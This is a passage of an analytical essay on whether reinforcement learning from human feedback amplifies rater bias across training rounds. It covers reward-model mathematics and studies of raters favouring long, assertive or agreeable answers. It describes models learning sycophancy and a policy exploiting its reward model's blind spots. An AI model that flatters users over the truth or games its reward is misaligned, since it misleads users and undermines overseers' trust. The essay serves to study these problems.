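# Does reinforcement learning from human feedback amplify rater bias over successive training rounds?

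## The proposed loop and what would count as amplification

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's comparisons between answers. A person reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one. Developers fit a second model to many such marks so that it can score any answer, then adjust the language model until its answers score highly. The method first became popular for simulated robots and Atari games, according to *RLHF Deciphered* (Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2024), and developers later applied it to chat models. It suits chat models because most people can judge qualities that nobody can write a formula for, such as which of two replies is funnier.

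When raters compare answers, they may favour long or confident ones for reasons the developers did not intend. Training might copy this bias into the model without strengthening it. More worryingly, training might strengthen the bias, and do so again each time the developers repeat the procedure. "Rater" here covers people, AI judges (language models that a developer prompts to compare answers) and simulated raters (programs that stand in for people in an experiment). A finding about one kind may not hold for another.

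### One round of RLHF

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) divides each round into collecting preferences, training a reward model on them, and optimising the policy against that reward model. The policy is the language model being trained. It usually starts as a model that has already learned from written examples how to follow instructions.

*Lecture 8* of Nathan Lambert's course on RLHF illustrates the collecting step with two answers about the capital of France. One is the single word "Paris". The other adds the date Paris became the capital and mentions the Eiffel Tower. The rater, assumed here to be a person, is asked only "Which response is better?" and picks the longer answer. The dataset gains one entry, which records the prompt, the two answers, and which of them won, but not the rater's reason. Some interfaces also let raters say how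 strongly they prefer the winner, for instance on an eight-point scale. Even then, according to *Preference Data*, a chapter of Lambert's book on RLHF, developers reduce the judgement to a win or loss before they train the reward model.

The reward model turns these wins and losses into scores. Most developers use a statistical model of paired comparisons that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

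P(A ≻ B | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

Here x is the prompt, A and B are the two answers, and the left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers A to B (written A ≻ B), given the prompt. The reward model gives the answers scores of r(x, A) and r(x, B), and e is the base of natural logarithms, about 2.718. If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. It rises to 73% if A scores 1 point higher than B, and to 88% if A scores 2 points higher.

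The labels are known and the scores are not, so training adjusts the scores until the formula assigns as high a probability as possible to the choices raters made. If 70 of 100 raters choose the longer answer about Paris, its best-fitting lead is the natural logarithm of 70/30, or about 0.85. Only differences between scores enter the formula, so a score means nothing by itself, and adding 10 to every score would change no prediction. Lambert observes that the single score for each answer has to combine helpfulness, tone, length and taste, along with the rater's culture and the interface she used.

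In the last step the developers train the policy to score highly without straying too far from where it began. They look for the policy π that makes the following quantity as large as possible:

E[r(x, y)] − (1/β) · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The letter y stands for an answer that the policy gives to prompt x, and E for the average over many prompts and answers, so the left-hand term is the policy's average score. π₀ is the model the policy started from. KL(π ‖ π₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a measure of how far the policy's answers have moved:

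KL(π ‖ π₀) = E[log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))]

where π(y | x) is the probability that the policy gives answer y to prompt x, π₀(y | x) is the starting model's probability for the same answer, and log is the natural logarithm. An answer that the starting model gave one time in ten, and that the trained policy gives four times in ten, contributes log 4, about 1.39. The average is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as they part.

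The factor β is the optimisation strength. A larger β shrinks the penalty and lets the policy move further from its starting point to get higher scores. Wolf and colleagues, like many others, instead write β for the weight of the penalty itself, so their β corresponds to 1/β in the formula above. The objective has an exact solution, which we can use to calculate how far a given difference in scores will shift the policy.

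The penalty is needed because the reward model was trained only on labels for answers like those of the starting model, so its scores for very different answers are extrapolations. A policy under hard optimisation tends to move towards such answers, and its score can keep rising after the quality of its answers has begun to fall. This problem is called overoptimisation. In iterated RLHF, which is one response to it, developers collect new labels on the latest policy's answers, retrain the reward model, and train the policy again, for as many rounds as their budget allows.

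Repeated retraining began as a way to fix unwanted model behavior. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) cites a talk by John Schulman on how retraining reward models on user data was used to reduce evasiveness and verbosity in ChatGPT. It adds that this retraining "induces a second feedback loop", which is the loop that raises the worry about amplified bias.

### Five steps that could make a bias grow

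Set out as a chain of claims, the worry runs as follows.

1. The criterion leaves room. It tells raters to pick the better answer without settling what "better" means.
2. Raters fill the room with a cheap cue, a property that they can judge faster than the quality it stands for.
3. The reward model learns to score the cue.
4. The policy, in pursuit of the score, shows the cue more often.
5. The next round's pairs come from that policy, so raters now judge "better" against a baseline that has already shifted.

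The rater comparing the two answers about Paris hasn't been told whether the user wanted a fact or a short introduction to the city. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that unclear instructions can introduce systematic bias into feedback as well as lower its quality. Not every gap in the criterion comes from carelessness, however. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that some tasks have no single correct preference, since the detailed answer that one user likes is too verbose for another. Even the instructions that commercial developers write, which are often very long, leave gaps. Lambert points out that a weakness such as sycophancy (flattering users or agreeing with them at the cost of truth) often lies outside the criteria anyone would think to give raters.

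The vagueness also makes the loop harder to test. Rater bias is a preference for a cue beyond what the intended criterion warrants, and if the criterion is only "better", it is unclear how much preference is warranted. Perhaps the longer answer about Paris really is better. To identify bias, a tester has to establish what was intended independently, by asking the user what she wanted or by comparing the labels with those that a more exact instruction produces.

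Suppose the user wanted only the fact. The rater might still choose the longer answer because it looks as though more work went into it, which takes a second to see, while checking the date takes a minute. How often real raters decide this way is an empirical question, but the loop requires only that they lean in the same direction when they do. If some raters lean towards long answers and others towards short ones, the resulting label noise averages out as labels accumulate, whereas a shared leaning remains. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) gives a simple model of the difference. If a fraction f of the labels comes from raters whose probability of choosing a certain kind of answer has moved by δ, the average label moves by f times δ. For example, if a fifth of the labels lean by 15 percentage points, the whole set leans by 3 points, however many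 labels it contains. The paper is about human raters under psychological strain, and its hypothesis has no measurements to support it yet, but the arithmetic holds for any leaning with a constant direction.

Preference labels show which answer is better but not why, as Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) stress in *Alignment Tampering*, and this begins to matter at the third step. If longer answers win more often, a reward model that adds points for length will predict the labels well, and nobody can tell from the data alone that the raters were supposed to judge something else. The reward gap for a trait is the average score of answers with it minus the average score of answers without it. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), which analyzes agreement with the user, rater bias can produce such a gap only through mixed pairs, in which one answer has the trait and the other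 doesn't. A pair of long answers, for example, contains no information about whether raters prefer long answers to short ones.

The fourth step follows from the objective if the starting model sometimes gives long answers and nothing else in the scores counts against them. Training then shifts probability from short answers to long ones, and the penalty limits the size of the shift.

The fifth step would turn a one-off shift into a growing one, depending on how raters choose between the new policy's answers, which the other four steps leave open. As Lambert says, a winning answer need not be good in any absolute sense; it only has to beat the alternative on the screen. In the second round the policy no longer offers the bare word "Paris". The rater may now see the sentence with the Eiffel Tower next to a full paragraph on the history of the city. If she habitually takes whichever answer contains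 more, she picks the paragraph, the reward model learns that paragraphs beat sentences, and a third round can go further still. But if she has a rough ideal in mind, say one informative sentence, then the habit that favoured the longer answer in the first round favours the shorter one in the second, and the new labels pull the policy back. A rater whose ideal shifts with what she has been reading would behave more like the rater who always picks the answer that contains more. The same raters, with the same labels in round one, could therefore produce growth or correction in round two, and the developers could not tell from the first round's data which to expect.

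No single publication seems to argue for the whole chain, from a vague criterion to a bias that grows over rounds, and its parts come from separate sources. The idea that a model's own output can worsen a bias in its later training data is older than the debate about chat models. *Data Feedback Loops* (2022) studies systems outside RLHF whose training sets grow in every round, with some new examples labelled by humans and others by the previous model. In RLHF, the rater judges the model's answers instead. The closest work within RLHF is *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterated RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026). It describes a policy that exploits its reward model's blind spots and thereby produces the data on which the next reward model trains, so retraining reinforces the original errors. This loop does run across rounds, but it starts with error in the reward model.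 The paper assumes that a true preference exists, and its argument does not depend on vague criteria or biased raters.

### Passing on, amplification and compounding

A critic who says that RLHF "amplifies" rater bias may mean any of several things, and they call for different evidence.

A round passes on a bias if the reward model's scores show the same bias as the labels, but the trained policy shows the trait no more often than the policy the round began with. If the bias is towards long answers, researchers can test the first condition by giving the reward model pairs of answers that match in content but differ in length, and checking whether the longer ones score higher. They can test the second by counting long answers before and after training. The reward model can favour long answers without the policy producing more of them, because optimisation may be too weak to change the policy,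 or the reward model may also favour another property that makes answers shorter.

Amplification has occurred if the policy shows the trait more often at the end of a round than at the start, on the same prompts. A claim that rater bias caused the increase should also be supported by a reward gap in favour of the trait and some reason to think the intended criterion did not warrant that gap. In older work on image classifiers, according to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's review, a model amplifies a bias when it shows the bias at a higher rate than its training data does. That definition does not transfer well to RLHF, because the rate in the preference data describes raters' choices between pairs of answers, while the policy's rate describes individual answers. A 70% rate in the data and a 60% rate in the policy therefore can't be usefully compared.

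Compounding is amplification that continues across rounds because each round builds on the last. The table gives invented figures for the percentage of long answers when each round starts from the policy the previous round produced. The table also includes correction, in which a later round reduces what an earlier one added.

| Outcome | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
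| Passing on | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Amplification in round 1 only | 40 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Compounding | 40 | 60 | 77 | 88 |
| Correction | 40 | 60 | 50 | 42 |

Results from round 1 alone cannot distinguish the last three rows. In the compounding row, the odds grow steadily, with the ratio of long answers to short ones multiplying by 2.25 each round. The percentage-point increases still shrink, from 20 to 17 and then 11, because the percentage cannot exceed 100.

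A rising row does not by itself prove compounding, because the definition also requires a particular cause. The raters may have changed between rounds for unrelated reasons. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists such drift among the common sources of error in preference data and suggests calibration tasks against it. Raters could relabel a fixed set of old pairs in every round, since any change in those labels must come from the raters. The policy may also still have been responding to the first reward model, in which case three rounds amount to one long one. The cleanest test is a second run with the same number of raters, labels and training steps, in which raters in every round compare answers from the original model. If long answers become just as common in that run, the shifted baseline of step five did not contribute to the rise. If they are less common there, the difference is what the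 feedback through new pairs contributed.

### Design choices that let rounds build on each other

Iterated RLHF is a family of procedures, and some of its members leave the loop less room than others.

Wolf and colleagues distinguish three starting points for the policy in each round: the original model, the latest policy, or a blend of old and new weights. A policy that restarts from the original model has to acquire the trait anew each time, so it inherits nothing directly. It can still inherit the trait indirectly, because its reward model may have learned from pairs that the previous, already altered policy wrote. The starting point is closely related to the reference for the KL penalty, which can be a fixed base model or, as Gauthier and colleagues note of practical algorithms, the previous round's policy. A fixed reference penalizes the policy's total movement since the first round,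 while a moving one penalizes only the movement within each round. With a moving reference, many small permitted steps can therefore add up to a large change.

Developers must also decide what to do with old labels. They can train the next reward model on the newest batch alone, on everything collected so far, or on a fixed-size sample from all batches. If they drop the old labels, the reward model may have no comparisons that include the bare word "Paris", so its score for such an answer would be an extrapolation. Keeping the old labels preserves that information, but also the old bias. If raters start to mark down long answers in round three, the round-one labels that favoured long answers will weaken the effect of the new ones. Developers face the same choice with the reward models themselves, which they can average across rounds or replace.

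The remaining choice is which answers to pair. Wolf and colleagues take both answers in a new pair from the latest policy, while Gauthier and colleagues pair one answer from the current policy with one from a reference policy. For a trait that an answer either has or lacks, this choice affects how many pairs are mixed, meaning that only one of the two answers has the trait. Let p be the share of the latest policy's answers that have the trait. If both answers come from that policy, independently of each other, a share 2p(1 − p) of the pairs is mixed, which is 50% at p = 0.5 but only 18% at p = 0.9. As p approaches 1, fewer and fewer labels can strengthen or correct the trait. Against a reference model that shows the trait 40% of the time, 58% of the pairs would still be mixed at p = 0.9, so raters would still choose for or against the trait in many pairs. Length behaves differently because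 two answers are hardly ever equally long, so a rater who favours the longer one can express that preference in almost every pair, however long both have become.

Commercial practice may not fit any of these schemes exactly. Lambert describes an outside vendor delivering labels in weekly batches, for answers from the current family of models but not necessarily the newest version. Some of the pairs may therefore come from an older version of the policy they help train.

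## What raters reward when asked which answer is better

Some published instructions give raters as little guidance as the question about Paris. For *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026), a paper on training models for tasks without checkable answers, three human experts compared stories in pairs and answered "Which story is better overall?", along with narrower questions about plot, character and faithfulness to the prompt. On the overall question, any two experts agreed in 76.8% to 84.8% of cases. The experts were evaluating a finished model, not labelling training data, but preference raters do much the same task.

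Two people choosing by coin toss would agree half the time. Suppose instead that everybody is drawn to the same story in each pair, and that each expert chooses it with probability q, independently of the others. Two experts then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which reaches 80% when q is about 0.89. On this simple model, experts with hardly any criterion made the shared choice about nine times in ten. The agreement rate doesn't show whether they were drawn to the better story or, say, the more ornate one. A check in the paper found no significant preference for longer or shorter stories.

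Developers who collect labels for training may give more guidance. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, report that crowdworkers for HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of human preferences, were instructed to pick the more helpful response as if they had written the request themselves. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports that the researchers behind InstructGPT, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, wrote labelling instructions and answered questions about edge cases in a shared chat room. They also tended to reject applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. That figure is a hiring threshold, not a measure of how often the hired raters agreed with each other. Such a screen will catch careless raters and raters with a bias that the researchers lack, but it will miss any bias the researchers share.

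### Confident answers and the errors people miss

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, asked one group of crowdworkers to rate answers from 1 to 5 by "whatever criteria you think are important", imagining how happy they would be with each answer as a user. A second group marked whether each of the same answers contained any of ten kinds of error, such as a false statement, a repeated passage or a refusal of a reasonable request. The 900 answers were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Most came from four language models, and the rest were reference texts from the datasets that supplied the tasks.

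The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered an answer's overall score. Refusals lowered it far more than factual errors or passages that misrepresented the request. The workers who marked errors also agreed with each other far more about refusals than about facts (0.94 against 0.64 on a scale that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect agreement). Refusals are easy to spot, whereas checking a fact takes work, so we'd expect this pattern if raters relied on whatever was easiest to judge. We'd also expect it if people simply mind a refusal more than a wrong detail, in which case the low weight on facts would not be a bias.

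A check within the experiment supports the first reading. Hosking and colleagues showed workers some answers that a model had written for a different request. These answers were irrelevant but no more likely to be false, and the researchers had told workers to judge facts regardless of the request. Workers still marked more factual errors and more self-contradictions in these answers. The researchers suspect that people form a quick impression of the whole answer, which then affects how they judge its parts.

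In their second experiment, the researchers manipulated a cue directly by putting a hidden instruction before the request. It told the model to answer assertively and persuasively, cautiously and uncertainly, in simple language, or in complex language. Crowdworkers marked errors in 1,500 of the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of 300 themselves to estimate the true error rate.

| Instruction to the model | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
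|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Assertive and persuasive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the answers where the researchers found the most. Complex language alone did not have this effect, since crowdworkers reported factual errors at similar rates in simple answers (5.1%) and complex ones (4.4%).

The percentages in the right-hand column come from a sample of 300 answers spread over five versions of the instruction, or about sixty for each, so the difference between 20.3% and 24.6% amounts to two or three answers. The people who checked the sample had also designed the experiment, and they concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased. The cautious instruction also raised refusals from 3.5% to 24%. Hosking and colleagues left refusals out of their main comparison and report that including them did not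 significantly change the conclusions. I would not rely on the claim that assertive answers contained more errors than ordinary ones. The safer finding is that people reported fewer errors in them even though the real number had not fallen.

Assertiveness also correlated with higher overall scores (0.68). The researchers note that this might mean raters reward an assertive tone, or that good answers tend to sound assertive.

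### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, looked for cues in labels that already existed. They took 15,000 pairs from the part of HH-RLHF that concerns helpfulness, where the raters were human crowdworkers. GPT-4 compared the two answers in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, politeness, authority of tone and agreement with what the user believed. Each comparison became a number φ, equal to +1 if the first answer had more of the feature, −1 if the second did, and 0 if they were level. The researchers then fitted a weight α to each feature so as to predict which answer the human had chosen:

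P(A ≻ B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the difference in scores calculated from named features. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in pairs held back from the fitting. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, predicted about 72%, so the 23 features account for nearly all of the larger model's accuracy.

No single feature changed an answer's probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. A gain of 6 points raises an evenly matched answer's chance of winning from 50% to 56%, which corresponds to a weight of about 0.24. Agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences was consistently among the strongest features, though an authoritative tone predicted the choice better in some versions of the analysis. Truthfulness also raised an answer's chances, so the preferences for agreement and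 truthfulness conflict only when the user is mistaken.

Sharma and colleagues tested that conflict separately. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. Five crowdworkers without internet access judged each pair of replies, one that corrected the user with an explanation and one that endorsed the mistake. To make the endorsement persuasive, the researchers had a model write 4,096 drafts and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. The crowdworkers tended to choose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize as false. They did not hold the mistaken belief themselves, so flattery can't explain their choices. Like the crowdworkers in Hosking's experiment, they had trouble telling a well-written falsehood from the truth.

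The analysis of existing labels leaves a different gap because it does not separate warranted from unwarranted agreement. Agreement is part of a good answer when the user is right or has stated a personal preference, such as one about her own wedding. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, at Meta, used a method that makes this distinction. They had an AI grader, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, rate each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation and judge whether the user's claim was valid. In a trial on 299 examples, the grader matched the majority of three human labellers 92% of the time. They applied the method to three collections of human preferences: HH-RLHF; Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two models' answers to their own requests; and Community Alignment, where people in five countries compare four answers at a time.

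| Dataset | Winner agrees more with the user | No difference | Winner agrees less | More agreeable answer's win rate, ignoring ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

The last column is calculated from the others and covers only the mixed pairs. In two of the three datasets, the preference for agreement is fairly close to the figure from Sharma and colleagues, although they held other features fixed and these are raw rates. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also cite Cheng and colleagues' analysis of four preference datasets, which found a small but significant difference in the same direction.

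Much of this preference looks reasonable once we know whether the user was right. HH-RLHF raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 14.5 points (the second column of the table minus the fourth) when the user had made a valid factual claim, but by only 3.4 points when the user had made an invalid claim about morals or personal relationships. In Community Alignment, the figure for such invalid claims was slightly negative. Chatbot Arena is the exception, since its raters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points in those cases. High stakes strengthened the preference for agreement in Chatbot Arena but weakened it in HH-RLHF.

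Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that their results weaken the simple explanation that people prefer agreement and models learn flattery from them. They attribute some of the variation to how each project collected its labels. Unlike hired raters, Arena voters judge replies to their own opinions, which may give them a motive to favor agreement. The three projects also differ in their users, topics and models, so nobody can yet attribute the difference to one cause.

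Their analysis also complicates the loop's second step. If most users in a dataset are right, raters may prefer the answer that agrees with the user in nearly every pair because it is correct, and a reward model may still learn to favor agreement in general. Training would then reward agreement even if the raters had no bias.

Other cues seem to have effects of similar size. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a test in which an AI judge that simply preferred longer answers matched 57.1% of human votes in Chatbot Arena. *Cheems* (2025), on Chinese-language reward models, found that human annotators favoured the longer answer when the difference in length was moderate and the shorter one when it was very large.

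### When neither answer is clearly better

A rater can only apply a criterion if the two answers differ on it. In *SEAL*, Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to judge all 160,800 answer pairs in HH-RLHF on helpfulness and harmlessness, the two qualities the dataset is meant to teach. It found neither answer better in 73% of the pairs. The researchers read some themselves and often couldn't tell the two answers apart either.

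They then took a public reward model that the open-source project OpenAssistant had trained on these human labels, among other data, and counted how often it gave the higher score to the answer the human had rejected. It did so for 26% of pairs, a rate they call alignment resistance. The paper's abstract applies this figure to the pairs where the AI judge disagreed with the human, but the calculation in the body covers the whole dataset. Among pairs where the AI judge had a preference, it sided with the human in 86% of those where the reward model agreed with the human label both before and after training on HH-RLHF, but in only 34% of those where the reward model disagreed with it both times. The two separately trained models therefore tended to reject the same human labels.

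A consistent bias would tend to lower that figure, so it does not imply that a quarter of the labels are biased. If raters reliably chose the more flattering answer, a reward model could match their choices by rewarding flattery. The labels it fails to match more likely follow no pattern it can pick up. Some will be careless clicks, some will reflect one person's taste, and some the reward model will have misjudged. The results of Sharma and colleagues fit this account, since neither their 23 features nor the much larger reward model could predict more than about 72% of the choices in the helpfulness part of the same dataset.

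Revel and colleagues did find one sign that tone affects the reward model's scores. When they had another model rewrite 1% of the pairs in a different tone while keeping the meaning, the share on which the reward model agreed with the human fell from 74% to 71%. A preferred answer was somewhat more likely to lose its higher score if the rewrite made its tone less positive. This finding concerns the reward model, which may have learned to favor a positive tone from something other than the raters.

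Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Position* that labels might also lack a pattern because the rater had no opinion to record. They draw on public opinion research, beginning with a 1964 study by Philip Converse in which many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question again months later. Ratings in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot replies, show similar inconsistency. One person saw the same exchange three times, in which a user wrote "Hello" and the model offered to help, and rated it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In about 20% of the 683 cases in PRISM where one person rated two identical or nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points.

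Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish raters who have no opinion from raters who improvise one based on whatever stands out. They examined 44 cases in which the same person gave the same exchange different ratings, and attributed 25 to the lack of an opinion and 14 to improvisation. The sample is small and the classification is their own reading of each case, but the distinction matters for repeated training rounds because raters with no opinion add noise, while those who improvise add bias if the same thing stands out to all of them, as a confident tone or a longer answer might.

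A rater may also consistently answer a different question from the one the developer meant to ask. "Helpful" might mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. Each could give the same label every time, so showing them the same pair twice wouldn't reveal the problem. If most raters shared a meaning that wasn't the developer's, their labels would be biased even though they looked careful.

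The paper also reports results from PluriHarms, in which people rated how harmful a single prompt was from 0 to 100 rather than comparing answers. More consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. When the researchers removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They take this as evidence that inconsistent ratings skew towards leniency.

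But random answers on a bounded scale could produce the same effect. Suppose a prompt deserves a 90. A rater who picks numbers at random will average 50, which lowers the group's mean even though the rater isn't lenient. If many of the prompts were clearly harmful, random answering alone would make careless raters look permissive. When raters choose between two answers, however, random choices pull the vote towards an even split and favour neither answer. The 18.6% therefore can't be used to estimate how many preference labels are wrong, and Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters would improve a reward model.

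### Would a more exact criterion help?

If vague instructions cause raters to rely on superficial cues, precise instructions should reduce that reliance. Researchers could test this by giving two groups the same pairs of answers, asking one group which answer is better and the other a more exact question, and comparing how much confidence, length and agreement influence each group's choices.

Hosking and colleagues had two groups give overall scores to the same answers, but one group worked through a list of errors first. That group's scores followed the marked errors more closely for almost every kind of error, so the list seems to have influenced what people counted. But the same people marked the errors and gave these scores, and we have already seen that a general dislike of an answer can lead someone to find errors in it. Such a person would mark the answer down twice, and her two judgements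 would match without either being more accurate. The comparison also didn't test whether people who had read the list paid less attention to an assertive tone, which is the question that matters most here.

*JudgmentBench* (2026) compares human raters who score answers against an explicit rubric with raters who make open comparisons, using answers whose quality level is known in advance. Rubric scores often failed to separate the answers, and about three-quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria ended in ties. Raters making open comparisons picked the better answer more often than chance, but under one assumption about the role of length, about 66% of that margin over chance was associated with length. The paper cautions that this may not be bias, since better answers may also be longer. The two methods also differ in more than wording, since raters give scores in one and choose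 between answers in the other.

Neither experiment changed the wording alone and measured which cues people then used. But Hosking's assertiveness result gives some reason to doubt that precise wording is enough. Raters had instructions to judge whether a response was factually incorrect and to check on Wikipedia or Google, yet they still missed errors in assertive answers. They earned 60 pence per pair, which at the reported median of more than £13 an hour implies that a typical worker spent less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error. I suspect that lack of time mattered more than the wording. If so, a developer who rewrites the instructions without paying for the time to check will still get labels that favour confident answers.

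### Random errors and regular ones

*Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) reports that image classifiers learned to recognize handwritten digits from data with 20 unreliable labels for every reliable one. If the 20 are spread evenly over the ten digits, each digit gets two, and the reliable label gives the correct digit a third, which is enough for the classifier to learn it. The classifiers also learned when the unreliable labels clustered on particular wrong digits, as long as the correct digit kept at least a small lead. An optimist might infer that biased human ratings would make a chat model only slightly worse.

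In *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that human raters make errors that are "regular, compactly describable, predictable". He argues that a model that learns to predict human feedback well must therefore learn the errors too. Research on disagreement between annotators gives some support to the premise that the errors are regular. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, this research often finds structure in the variation between labels.

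The two arguments concern different errors, one random and the other systematic. Suppose careful raters choose an accurate answer over a false but confident one 80% of the time. If 40% of the labels come from people who choose at random, the accurate answer gets 0.6 × 80% + 0.4 × 50% = 68% of the labels. Its lead in the reward model's scores shrinks from 1.39 to 0.75, but it still scores higher. If the same 40% always favor the confident answer instead, the accurate one gets only 0.6 × 80% = 48% of the labels and scores lower.

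The experiments with digits cover the first case, and they would also cover a weaker version of the second. If only 10% of the labels came from people who always choose confidence, 72% of all labels would still favor the accurate answer. That would be enough for a classifier, which only needs to rank the correct class first. But the size of a reward model's scores matters as well as their order, and here the confident answer would score somewhat higher than it should.

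Many preference pairs also have no correct label, because the two answers are equally good. Careful raters split evenly on these pairs, so if a tenth of the labels instead go to whichever answer sounds more confident, that answer wins 55% of the time. The AI judge in Revel's study rated 73% of pairs in HH-RLHF as equal on the qualities that matter. If that figure is even roughly right, cues such as confidence could decide the outcome for many pairs.

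Yudkowsky goes much further, concluding that a system that perfectly learned what raters reward, and perfectly maximized it, would kill them. The preference studies provide no evidence about perfect learning or unlimited maximization. They do support a weaker form of his premise, that some human errors are regular enough for a model to learn. In existing datasets, these errors appear as leanings of a few percentage points, often mixed with sensible preferences. How far leanings of that size can move a policy depends on how strongly developers optimize it against the learned reward.

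## How a small bias in the labels becomes a larger change in the model

Agreement with a user's false belief is a convenient case for working out how much optimisation amplifies a bias, because an answer either endorses the belief or doesn't. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, Itai Shapira, Gerdus Benadè and Ariel Procaccia derive the conditions under which training against a learned reward makes a model more sycophantic. In one of their prompts, a user asks whether muscle can turn into fat if you don't exercise, and adds that she thinks it can. A sycophantic answer tells her she is basically right, and a corrective one explains that muscle doesn't become fat. A user can also imply a false belief, for example by asking why experts lie about climate change. The researchers count only agreement with stated or implied false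 beliefs, not mistakes a model makes without any hint of what the user thinks.

### How scores change the policy

Training looks for the policy π with the highest average score, minus a penalty of 1/β times its KL divergence from the starting model π₀. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives the solution for a single prompt in a few lines of calculus. If the probability of an answer y rises slightly, the objective changes at the rate

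r(y) − (1/β) · [log(π(y) / π₀(y)) + 1]

At the best policy, this rate is the same for every answer. If one answer had a higher rate than the others, moving a little probability towards it would improve the objective. Setting the rate equal to a constant and solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π₀(y) · exp(β · r(y)) / Z

where Z is the average of exp(β · r(y)) over the starting model's answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1.

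Training in this idealized form only multiplies the probabilities of answers the starting model could already give, so an answer with a probability of zero stays at zero. If two answers are equally likely at the start and one scores 0.5 points higher, training at β = 4 makes that answer exp(4 × 0.5), or about 7.4, times as likely as the other.

To see what happens to a trait, let g(y) be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Let w(y) = exp(β · r(y)) / Z be the factor by which training multiplies the answer's probability. Over the starting model's answers, w averages 1. The agreement rate before training is the average of g, and the rate afterwards is the average of g times w, so

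change in the rate = E₀[g · w] − E₀[g] · E₀[w] = Cov₀(g, w)

E₀ and Cov₀ are the average and the covariance over the starting model's answers. A covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together, so agreement rises exactly when the starting model's agreeing answers tend to have larger multipliers. Shapira and colleagues prove this for any bounded trait, so the equation would also cover a measure of confidence, for example.

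For a yes-or-no trait the result becomes simpler still. Let p be the share of the starting model's answers that agree, m₁ the average of exp(β · r) over those answers, and m₀ the same average over the answers that correct the user. Then

change in the rate = p · (1 − p) · (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Everything else on the right is positive, so the sign depends on m₁ − m₀, the gap in exponential moments. Training multiplies the starting odds (the share of agreeing answers divided by the share of correcting ones) by m₁/m₀.

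When β is small, exp(β · r) is close to 1 + β · r, so the change is roughly β · p · (1 − p) times the difference in average scores, called the reward gap for agreement, or the mean gap. As β grows, the exponential gives more weight to the highest-scoring answers in each group, and the mean gap becomes a less reliable predictor of the change.

### How labels create the gap

In the Bradley–Terry formula, the difference between two answers' scores equals the logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. A reward model that fits the labels perfectly therefore has a mean gap of

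mean gap = average over mixed pairs of log[P / (1 − P)]

where P is the probability that raters choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one. Shapira and colleagues call the right-hand side the mixed-pair bias statistic. Pairs in which both answers agree with the user don't enter the average.

The statistic can be positive even when raters don't share a political or factual outlook. If they favour whichever side the user took, it can be positive for prompts asserting either side of an issue. A rater may prefer the agreeing answer because she finds it kinder or because she holds the same misconception as the user. The researchers conjecture that shared misconceptions make the bias strongest where people label answers to their own prompts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a strong preference for agreement among Chatbot Arena's voters, which fits this conjecture but doesn't test it.

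### A 60% preference worked through

This example is an original calculation with invented inputs. The starting model agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of mixed pairs. All agreeing answers have the same score, and so do all correcting answers. The gap between the two scores is log(60/40), or about 0.41, and training multiplies the odds of agreement by 1.5 to the power β. The last column repeats the calculation with a random quarter of the labels flipped, which lowers the 60% to 0.75 × 60% + 0.25 × 40% = 55%.

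| Optimisation strength β | Factor on the odds | Agreement after training | With a quarter of labels flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 1.5 | 27.3% | 23.4% |
| 5 | 7.6 | 65.5% | 40.5% |
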